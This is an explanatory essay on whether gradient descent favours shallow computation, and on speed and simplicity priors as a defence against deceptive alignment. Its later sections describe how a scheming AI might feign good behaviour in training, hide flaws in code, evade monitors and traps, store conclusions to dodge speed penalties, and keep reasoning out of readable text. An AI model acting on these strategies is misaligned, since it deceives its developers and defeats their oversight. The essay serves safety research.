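A direct test needs a shallow solution and a deeper one that agree on the training data but differ on new data. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative test of this kind. The model had to combine two facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", to give the year Barack's wife was born. It had to answer in a single pass, without writing down "Michelle".

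The training data contained 40,000 randomly generated facts about 2,000 invented entities, along with about 274,000 two-step facts derived from 95% of those facts. One set of test questions used new combinations of facts from the same 95%. Another combined facts from the remaining 5%, which the model had seen only individually.

A transformer could fit the training data by memorising the answer to each two-step question separately. It could also find the intermediate entity in its lower layers and use it to look up the final answer in its upper layers. Memorising takes one step, but only the two-step method can answer new questions.

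Wang and colleagues trained an 8-layer transformer, which exceeded 99% accuracy on the training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, its accuracy on new combinations of familiar facts had never been above 9.2%. That accuracy became almost perfect only after around 50 times as many steps. This kind of improvement, long after a model has fitted its training data, is called grokking.

To see what had changed inside the model, they ran it on a question and replaced one internal vector with the corresponding vector from a slightly different question. If the answer changed, the model was using that vector. Replacing the layer 5 vector that should represent the intermediate entity barely changed the answer when the model first fitted the training data, but had a large effect later. The model probably memorised most of the answers first and learned to do the second step afterwards.

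Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much the model has to store. Memorising requires storing about 314,000 facts of both kinds. The two-step method requires at most 80,000, because the lower and upper layers each need at most one copy of the 40,000 original facts. Weight decay favours the method that stores less, and stronger weight decay did make the change happen sooner.

This agrees with most of the selection argument. The model learned the one-step solution first, but the deeper solution replaced it even after the training error had become very small, because weight decay and an Adam-type optimiser kept changing the weights. The order also depended on the data. With 18 two-step facts for each original fact instead of about 7, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data.

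*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) disputes the claim that memorising comes first. It reports that models already follow the two-step route on familiar kinds of question before grokking, and that later training fits memorised facts into this structure. If so, the experiment gives less support to the idea that shallow solutions come first. Memorising also may not use fewer layers, even though it takes fewer sequential steps, because the model could spread the memorised answers over all eight.

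### Facts stored in the wrong layers

Wang and colleagues' model never learned to combine the facts it had seen only individually, even after 2 million training steps. To use a fact in the second step of a combination, the model needs a copy of it in the upper layers. No training example required such a copy for these facts, so training did not produce one. In this limited sense, the selection argument is right that gradient descent builds only what the training data require.

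Reusing the same layers can solve this problem, because every fact is then available at every step. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) ran the input through the same block of four layers several times. With two or more passes, the model learned to combine facts it had seen only individually, while an ordinary 8-layer model, which does as much computation as two passes, did not.

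These looped models are also evidence against the idea that short initial paths prevent deep solutions. Kohli and colleagues set the final weights in every module to zero at the start, so only the path that skipped every module initially carried gradient to the input, as with SkipInit's zero multipliers. A model with eight passes still eventually learned to follow chains of up to 16 facts, although the training data made this easier by introducing longer chains only after the model had mastered shorter ones.

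Looping is not always enough. In Zhang and Chen (2026), *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, neither a standard 8-layer transformer nor an ordinary looped model answered more than 1.2% of the questions that combined facts from outside the two-step training examples. The difference from Kohli and colleagues' result is likely due to the training data, which contained only two or four two-step examples per original fact, compared with about seven in their experiment.

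Zhang and Chen then built looped models that explicitly feed the intermediate answer from the first pass into the second. In one design, the first pass could answer a single-fact question and the second could copy that answer. Because of this unintended shortcut, training on single-fact questions no longer had to teach the second pass to recall facts. The design's accuracy on the difficult two-step questions peaked at 78–91% in four runs, then fell to 6–56%. When they blocked the copying, three of the four runs ended at 88–95% and the other at 44%.

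This experiment is the clearest evidence for the mechanism behind the selection argument, because it changes only whether the shortcut is available. A shortcut that gives the right answer can remove the training signal that would have maintained a more general computation. But the effect depends on a particular design, and the model had learned the general computation before losing it.

Larger language models also struggle to combine separately learned facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes models, including Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on invented facts. The models recalled each fact perfectly and could combine facts by writing out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer directly. This may be another case of facts stored in the wrong layers. The result is weaker evidence about what gradient descent prefers, because the test doesn't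 show that a model could have learned a deeper solution just as easily.

### Shortcuts through long sequences

Long sequences also allow solutions of different depths. Suppose a network reads 100 instructions, each of which either flips a switch or leaves it alone, and has to work out whether the switch ends up on. It could update the switch's position 100 times in sequence, or it could combine the instructions in pairs and keep combining the results, finishing after seven rounds. It could also count all the flips at once and check whether the total is odd, which takes a single transformer layer.

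Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 tasks of this kind. For every task, the best models were more than 99% accurate on new sequences similar to the training data. On the switch task, accuracy fell when the number of flips had been rare in training, as we would expect if the models were counting. It also fell on longer sequences. A recurrent network, which reads one instruction at a time, remained perfectly accurate.

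The networks learned shallow solutions that generalised poorly, but their depth limited which solutions they could learn. With at most 16 layers, they could not have carried out 100 updates in sequence. Only the networks with about seven layers or more could have used the pairing method, which works for any number of flips. Liu, Ash and colleagues did get transformers to learn the step-by-step method by training them to write down intermediate results.

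*Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (2022) describes a cleaner comparison, using a task in which each variable in a chain depends on an earlier one. Models trained on only the first five variables had no shortcut available. Training on the last variable as well gave the models more information but also made a shortcut possible, and they did worse on the variables just after the fifth, which they had not been trained to predict. This supports the idea that an available shortcut can displace step-by-step reasoning.

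Training does not always find the shallowest solution, though. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to follow 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. For three objects, one method needs only a fixed number of layers for a sequence of any length, but none of the models appeared to learn it. They combined neighbouring rearrangements into longer and longer groups, which takes about seven rounds for a sequence of 100. The fixed-depth method may be harder to learn, in which case depth alone does not determine which solution gradient descent finds.

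Some of the models began with a shallow calculation. They first learned to tell whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which a few layers can compute, and only later learned to find the final order. With three objects, knowing this narrows the six possible orders to three, which still leaves a large error, so training continues. Other models learned both together, and these tended to do better on long sequences. Which route a model took depended mainly on its architecture and starting weights, and in some cases on the order of the training data.

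Learning a shortcut early can also shape a network's final solution without preventing it from learning a deeper computation. Li and colleagues took pretrained Pythia models and first trained them to predict only whether the number of swaps was odd or even. The models switched to the method that starts with this calculation, and they kept using it even after they had learned the full task.

The evidence from ordinary language is less direct. *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that deeper models were generally better at combining familiar words and sentence structures in new ways, even after correcting for how well each model predicted text. But most of the improvement came from adding the first few layers, and performance on several tests quickly levelled off. This could be because training prefers shallow solutions, or because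 a few layers are enough to solve the tests.

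## Would a preference for shallow computation be a simplicity bias or a speed bias?

A preference for shallow computation would be a limited kind of speed bias, because it would favour solutions with few sequential steps, however much work each step involves. It would also be a simplicity bias if every extra step made a solution longer to describe. That is partly true of standard transformers, whose layers each have their own weights, but not of models that run the same layers repeatedly. The distinction matters for AI safety because some researchers hope that a speed bias would make deceptive models less likely.

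### Description length, running time, circuit size and circuit depth

The description length of a program is the number of bits needed to write it down. A simplicity prior gives shorter programs more probability. In the standard version, due to Ray Solomonoff, a program of ℓ bits has a weight of 2^(−ℓ), regardless of how long it runs. This weight is the chance of writing the program by tossing a coin for each bit.

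Running time is the number of steps a program takes, either on average or on the slowest input. It cannot define a prior by itself, because we can add unused code to any program without slowing it down. Infinitely many programs are therefore equally fast, and they cannot all have the same positive probability. Hubinger (2022) points out in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that a prior based on running time also needs something like a simplicity term.

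Jürgen Schmidhuber described the original Speed Prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) and *The Speed Prior* (2002). He started from the rule that the total probability of everything a computer cannot produce within time t should be inversely proportional to t. To sample from this prior, we toss a coin until it lands heads, and if that takes i tosses, we set a time limit of 2^i steps. We then run a program made of random bits, and halve the limit each time the program reads another bit.

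*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) showed that this gives a program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps a weight of about 2^(−2ℓ)/t, and proposed a variant with a weight of 2^(−ℓ)/t. The table compares program A, which has 100 bits and takes 2^20 steps (about a million), with program B, which has 105 bits and takes 2^10 steps (about a thousand).

| Prior | Weight of A | Weight of B | Favoured program |
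|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | 2^(−100) | 2^(−105) | A, by a factor of 32 |
| Schmidhuber | 2^(−220) | 2^(−220) | Neither |
| Filan and colleagues | 2^(−120) | 2^(−115) | B, by a factor of 32 |

Schmidhuber's speed prior penalises one extra bit of program length as much as quadrupling the running time. It penalises length more heavily than Solomonoff's prior does, so it favours simplicity as well as speed.

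These priors are theoretical tools. Filan and colleagues proved that a predictor using their variant makes few errors on any fixed sequence that some program can compute in polynomial time. The number of errors grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length. But the best method they found for calculating the prior takes doubly exponential time in general, which is far too slow for training a network.

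The other two measures apply to circuits, which are fixed arrangements of simple gates without loops. Circuit size is the total number of gates, and circuit depth is the number of gates on the longest route from an input to an output. A neural network with a fixed number of layers is more like a circuit than a program with no limit on its running time. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a survey of this research, treats running time, circuit size and circuit depth as a family of speed measures. Hubinger notes that circuit size is partly a simplicity measure too, because listing a circuit's gates describes it.

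### A loop and a lookup table

Suppose a short rule scrambles a 20-bit number, and we want the result of applying the rule a million times. We could run the rule in a loop, or use a lookup table that stores the final answer for each of the 1,048,576 possible inputs. The loop and the table compute the same function.

The table below assumes that the rule takes 100 gates arranged 10 deep, and that a selector, which picks one of two stored values, counts as one gate. To turn the loop into a circuit, we need a separate copy of the rule for every repetition.

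| Measure | Loop | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | About 2,000 bits | 21 million bits |
| Running time | 100 million steps | About 40 steps |
| Circuit size | 100 million gates | 21 million gates |
| Circuit depth | 10 million gates | 20 gates |

The loop has the shorter description, but the lookup table does better on the other measures. If the loop repeated only 1,000 times, its circuit would have 100,000 gates, far fewer than the lookup table's, but at 10,000 gates deep it would still be the deeper of the two.

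The lookup table runs quickly as a program but needs a large circuit, because a program can read one entry and ignore the rest, whereas a circuit uses all its gates every time. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a comment on Carauleanu's *Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?* (2021). Standard neural networks, like circuits, use all their parts every time.

Hubinger argues that a strong enough penalty on running time or circuit depth always leads to a lookup table that memorises everything. A reader of his post replied that this is wrong for depth. The depth of a lookup table grows with the logarithm of its number of entries, so a rule that needs fewer steps is shallower. For example, checking whether a binary number is odd takes only its last bit, while a table of a million entries needs 20 rounds of selection. Pressure towards low depth therefore favours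 memorising only if the real rule takes more steps than a lookup.

Two computations can also differ in depth but not in size or simplicity. In the switch task described earlier, combining 100 instructions takes 99 operations whether we combine them one after another or in pairs. Both methods have short descriptions, but the first is 99 operations deep and the second is 7.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment on two-step questions, simplicity and low depth favoured different solutions, because memorising the answers took fewer steps but required storing more facts. The model eventually learned the simpler solution, with help from weight decay.

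### Separate weights and shared weights

Depth and description length are more closely linked in a standard transformer than in a program, because the transformer cannot loop within a forward pass. To apply the same rule in ten layers, it has to store the rule in the weights of all ten, so each extra step lengthens the description.

This matters more when the two-step task is extended to longer chains. If each step needs its own copy of the 40,000 original facts, a standard transformer must store up to 640,000 facts to follow a chain of 16 steps. A looped model needs only 40,000 for a chain of any length. Suppose that memorising the answers always takes 314,000 facts, as it did for two steps. In the standard transformer, following the chain would then have a shorter description than memorising only for chains of up to seven steps. In the looped model, it would have the shorter description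 for chains of any length.

A bias towards short descriptions would therefore tend to discourage long chains in a standard transformer and encourage them in a looped one. This fits Kohli and colleagues' finding that looped models could learn chains of up to 16 facts, although the training schedule also helped.

Depth and description length are only loosely linked, even in a standard transformer. A wide layer can store many memorised answers without adding depth, so a shallow solution can still take a long description. Counting weights can also overestimate the description length of a deep solution. If ten layers have nearly the same weights, we can describe one of them and list the small differences. Jacobs and colleagues' vision model may be an example, since a copy with only two distinct layers recovered most of its accuracy.

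Weight decay is the nearest thing in ordinary training to a penalty on description length, but it penalises the sum of the squared weights, not the number of modules in use. Suppose a module multiplies its input by a and then by b, and adds the result to the running sum. If the task needs ab = 1, the smallest possible value of a² + b² is 2. Four modules could each supply a quarter of the result with a = b = ½, giving each a sum of squares of ½ and a total of 2 again. In this simple case, the penalty is the same whether one module does the work or four share it.

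### Every pass costs the same

A standard network performs the same number of multiplications whatever its weights are. Even if training sets a module's weights to zero, the computer still multiplies by them. It is therefore unclear why a preference for fast programs would be relevant to training such a network.

This objection came up in a debate about scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticise the argument that training will probably produce schemers because so many different goals are compatible with scheming. In the discussion that followed, Belrose objected to drawing conclusions about gradient descent from Solomonoff's theory or from priors over circuits, since gradient descent works very differently. One participant argued that speed priors and circuit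 priors do not apply because deep learning adjusts the weights of a circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed.

The objection is right that ordinary training does not reward a network for finishing early. Two sets of weights that make the same predictions have the same loss, even if one uses 5 layers and the other uses 50. But training could still be biased towards simplicity or low depth, because a fixed network can compute very different things depending on its weights.

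*Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* explains how a bias towards simplicity can arise even when all programs have the same length. If every program has 100 bits, a rule that needs 60 bits leaves 40 bits free, so 2^40 programs implement it. A rule that needs 80 bits leaves only 20 free, so a program chosen at random is about a million times more likely to implement the simpler rule. Louis (2024) describes a similar hypothesis about neural networks, in which far more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complicated ones. Under this hypothesis, the imbalance is the main source of the networks' inductive bias, and the choice of optimiser matters much less.

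The same reasoning can produce a preference for few steps. Suppose that a random module is 1,000 times less likely to perform a useful step than to do nothing harmful. In a network of 54 modules, there are four times as many ways to place 11 steps in order as to place 10, but the extra step requires another module with exactly the right weights. Solutions with 11 steps are therefore about 250 times rarer, and their longer running time plays no part in this. In a looped model, repeating a step needs no new weights, so this source of the preference would disappear. A bias towards low depth in a standard network could therefore be a simplicity bias rather than a speed bias.

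Circuit depth can also vary within a fixed number of layers. If a trained network ignores a module's output, we can leave that module out of a description of what the network computes, and the longest chain of modules that remains may be much shorter. Wang and colleagues' transformer ran eight layers on every question, both when it memorised answers and when it looked up two facts in sequence. The amount of computation per pass stayed the same while the method went from one step to two.

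Training can favour computations with few steps even in a network with a fixed running time, but not because they save time. The preference would have to come from the starting weights, the path of gradient descent or the number of specific weights that each step needs. An exception is a network that is short of layers, where the task needs every available step. Using a step for something else then makes the predictions worse, and the loss penalises it.

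### Does training already favour few layers?

A commenter on the 2022 survey asked whether gradient descent on deep networks already has a bias towards minimal depth. As evidence, the commenter cited papers by Galanti and colleagues on when image networks separate the classes, by Huh and colleagues on low-rank features, and by Veit and colleagues on short paths. The commenter suggested that researchers could adjust how strongly training favours speed by finding and changing whatever causes this bias.

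Galanti and colleagues' paper supports the claim best. The commenter summarises it as showing that a network deeper than its task requires mostly ignores the extra depth. The results are close to this, but the experiments covered only plain image classifiers trained with weight decay. They also do not show that training found the method with the fewest steps, since networks that all used eight layers might have needed only five.

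The commenter infers from Huh and colleagues' paper that high-rank functions would have to use short chains of layers. Multiplying many matrices tends to leave only a few strong directions, so a long chain has trouble computing a high-rank function. The inference is reasonable for plain networks, which got worse at fitting high-rank linear functions as they got deeper, but it places no limit on long chains that compute low-rank functions.

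The argument is also much weaker for residual networks. In the earlier example, ten plain layers that multiplied one direction by 1 and another by 0.8 left the second direction at 11% of the first. If ten residual modules instead each add 0.1 times the first direction and 0.08 times the second, the two directions are scaled by 1.1^10 (about 2.59) and 1.08^10 (about 2.16), which leaves the second at 83% of the first. Because the skip connections preserve both directions, even a long chain can have high rank.

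Veit and colleagues' paper gives the least support, although its title sounds the most relevant. According to the commenter, it argues that most of the computation relevant to decisions goes through shallow pathways. But they measured the paths of the gradient, which can be short even if the forward computation is deep. Normalisation also shortens these gradient paths before training starts.

None of the three papers tests large language models, and none compares two solutions that fit the same data and differ only in depth. They also don't show that training reduces total computation, so they are not evidence of a general bias towards speed.

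### Would a bias towards speed prevent deception?

The 2022 survey presents speed priors as a possible way to prevent deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model has goals its developers did not intend, and behaves well in training so that training does not change those goals. A Solomonoff-style simplicity prior might favour such a model if its goals are simpler to specify than the ones its developers want. A speed prior might favour an honest model, because a deceptive one needs extra computation to work out why and how to behave well.

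An anonymous author makes the case for speed in *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), by comparing three kinds of model:

| Model | What it stores | What it has to work out each time |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A close approximation of the intended goal | How to achieve the goal |
| Simple deceptive | A very simple goal of its own | Why it should do well in training, what training rewards, and how to do it |
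| Fast deceptive | Both goals and a test for whether it has left training | The result of the test, and how to achieve the chosen goal |

The fast deceptive model has a slightly longer description than the honest one and runs slightly slower, so neither a simplicity bias nor a speed bias would favour it. The simple deceptive model has a shorter description than the honest one but takes longer to run. Whether training favours the simple deceptive model or the honest one therefore depends on how heavily it weights description length relative to running time.

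The anonymous author expects that storing a fact usually takes fewer resources than working it out again, which means searching through several possibilities. However, the priors described above weigh description length against running time in a way that strongly favours the simple deceptive model. Suppose that storing the intended goal takes 20 extra bits and that working it out makes the model 10% slower. In the variant by Filan and colleagues, doubling the running time adds a penalty of one bit, so the 10% slowdown adds only 0.14 bits. The deceptive model would have to be about a million times slower to cancel its 20-bit advantage, or about a trillion times slower under Schmidhuber's original prior.

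The argument therefore needs a much harsher penalty on time. A penalty proportional to the number of steps, rather than to its logarithm, could be harsh enough. If the 10% is 1,000 steps, a penalty of one bit per 50 steps would cancel the 20 bits.

Since networks normally run a fixed number of layers, the anonymous author proposes creating the penalty during training. Developers would let the network run only a few times before each action, and increase the number only if it performed badly. The simple deceptive model uses the same strategy for the task as the honest one but needs extra time to select it, so the honest model should become good enough first. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* objects that this would take too much computation to be practical, and that one more run could add enough computation to make honest and deceptive models possible at the same time.

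The proposal also addresses only one route to deception. A model might instead acquire the wrong goal early in training, before it understands its situation, and later learn to protect that goal. The anonymous author accepts that a preference for speed would not necessarily prevent this.

### Hubinger's objections

Hubinger points out that a deceptive model with memory could get around a speed penalty by working out once what training rewards and then looking up the answer. The penalty would then apply only to the lookup. The anonymous author agrees that speed priors become ineffective if a model can carry memories from one training episode to the next. A model could also store the answer in its weights, which would make the model's description longer but hardly slow it down.

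Another objection concerns networks that search for an algorithm while they run. Hubinger had argued in an earlier post, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, that searching for the fastest algorithm is not the fastest way to find an algorithm. A quick search tends to find an algorithm that is easy to reach, which probably means a simple one. So even if training selected a network for speed, the algorithm the network found could be as prone to deception as one selected for simplicity. Carauleanu compares this to writing a program as quickly as possible, which does not guarantee that the program runs quickly.

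How serious this is depends on how often the network uses the algorithm it finds. Suppose one search takes 1,000 steps and finds an algorithm that runs in 50, and another takes 5,000 steps and finds one that runs in 10. If the network uses the algorithm once, the totals are 1,050 and 5,010 steps, so a speed bias favours the shorter search, even though it finds the slower algorithm. The totals are equal after 100 uses, and beyond that the longer search takes fewer steps overall. Carauleanu makes the related point that a penalty on the whole network's running time also puts some pressure on the algorithm inside it.

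Researchers disagree about whether the objection succeeds. The anonymous author does not fully accept Hubinger's proof, and Belrose thinks Hubinger is very probably wrong that minimal circuits can be deceptive. Hubinger notes that a simplicity prior has a similar problem, because the simplest search does not necessarily look for algorithms that are simple by the same standard.

He also argues that speed priors generalise badly. His example is a model that simulates balls bouncing in a box. If balls collide only with their neighbours during training, a fast model can check only neighbouring pairs. With 1,000 balls and 10 neighbours each, that takes 5,000 comparisons instead of 499,500, but the model will fail once the balls mix. The rule that covers all pairs is simpler and generalises better.

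A preference for low depth gives much less reason to take this shortcut. A parallel computer can check all the pairs at once, then combine each ball's results two at a time. Combining takes 10 rounds for 999 other balls and 4 rounds for 10 neighbours, so the shortcut saves 99% of the work but only 6 rounds.

Hubinger's argument about model size also favours a penalty on depth over a penalty on size. As a network gets larger, its error on new data can rise until the network is just big enough to fit the training data, then fall as it grows further, so choosing the smallest network that fits would give poor results. But Hubinger notes that language models perform about equally well across a wide range of width-to-depth ratios, so a penalty on depth need not hurt much. The comparison by Dey and colleagues, in which a 32-layer model beat a 179-layer one with about as many parameters, is consistent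 with this. It does not show that a very shallow model would be good enough, and removing layers from language models often damages their reasoning.

The human brain is another reason to think that a system under speed pressure could still be capable. According to Hubinger, brains have a lot of memory but carry out sequential steps slowly, so they rely more on stored knowledge than on long calculations. He still doubts that a speed prior alone could solve deception, but thinks that moving towards speed would probably improve safety overall, possibly with some loss of performance.

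### How much would scheming slow a model down?

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, divides a scheming model's extra reasoning into three parts. The model has to decide that doing well in training serves its goals, and keep checking whether it is time to act against its developers. It may also try to undermine them before then, for instance by hiding flaws in code. Carlsmith thinks the decision could be easy but the checks could be hard if developers monitor the model closely and set traps for it. Undermining the developers without being caught would take still more reasoning.

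He then estimates how much computation the decision alone uses. He supposes that each pass through a 1,000-layer network has at most 10,000 sequential steps and that the decision takes ten of them. If the model cannot start on its task until it has decided, it loses at least 0.1% of its computation. He also assumes that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most 0.0001% of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. He concludes that the loss in speed probably outweighs the gain in simplicity.

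The two percentages are not directly comparable, though. A millionth of a trillion parameters is a million parameters. Even at one bit each, using a million fewer parameters would reduce the penalty under Filan and colleagues' prior by a million bits, while running 0.1% longer would increase it by about 0.0014 bits. That prior probably exaggerates the importance of parameters in a network that has a trillion of them whether or not they are all necessary. But it shows that the result depends almost entirely on how parameters are weighted against running time, which nobody has measured for gradient descent.

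Carlsmith calls his calculation rough and lists several ways it could fail. The model might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its task, run layers repeatedly to get more steps, or remember its decision. Both effects are also so small that other details of training, such as when it stops, could easily matter more.

The harm to performance also depends on whether the model has layers to spare. If the task needs all 10,000 steps, using ten for something else will hurt performance, and ordinary training will discourage it. Diverting ten steps may do no harm if the task needs only 5,000. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that language models used deeper layers for harder problems, which suggests that models may often have some steps to spare, but their test did not measure how many.

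### Fewer steps in sequence, not less work

Pressure towards low depth would penalise some forms of deception more than others. Suppose a task takes 30 steps and the reasoning needed for deception takes 10. If the model has to finish that reasoning before it can start the task, the computation is 40 steps deep. If it can do both at once and combine the results in one step, the depth is 31, although the total work is 41 steps. A stored conclusion would add even less. The pressure would therefore mainly penalise models that have to work out their plan from scratch before each action.

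A limit on depth also limits the longest computation, not the average one. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reports an argument by Paul Colognese that this leaves room for bad behaviour on easy tasks. If the hardest task needs 40 layers and an easy one needs 15, the model has 25 spare layers on the easy task. A penalty on average running time would discourage the use of these layers, but a fixed maximum would not.

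In an ordinary 32-layer transformer, a chain of hidden computation can go through at most 32 layers, however long the text is. Writing out reasoning gets around this limit because each written token becomes input for another pass through all the layers. After writing 1,000 tokens, the model could have carried out a chain of computation up to 32,000 layers long.

A low-depth model could therefore still make long plans, but it would have to write down intermediate results. This might help people notice deception, and Carlsmith mentions making models plan in readable text as one way to put pressure on schemers. The benefit depends on whether the text reveals what the model is working out. It also depends on the architecture, because a looped model can run the same layers many times without writing anything. For example, Kohli and colleagues run a four-layer block eight times, which gives 32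 layers of hidden computation.
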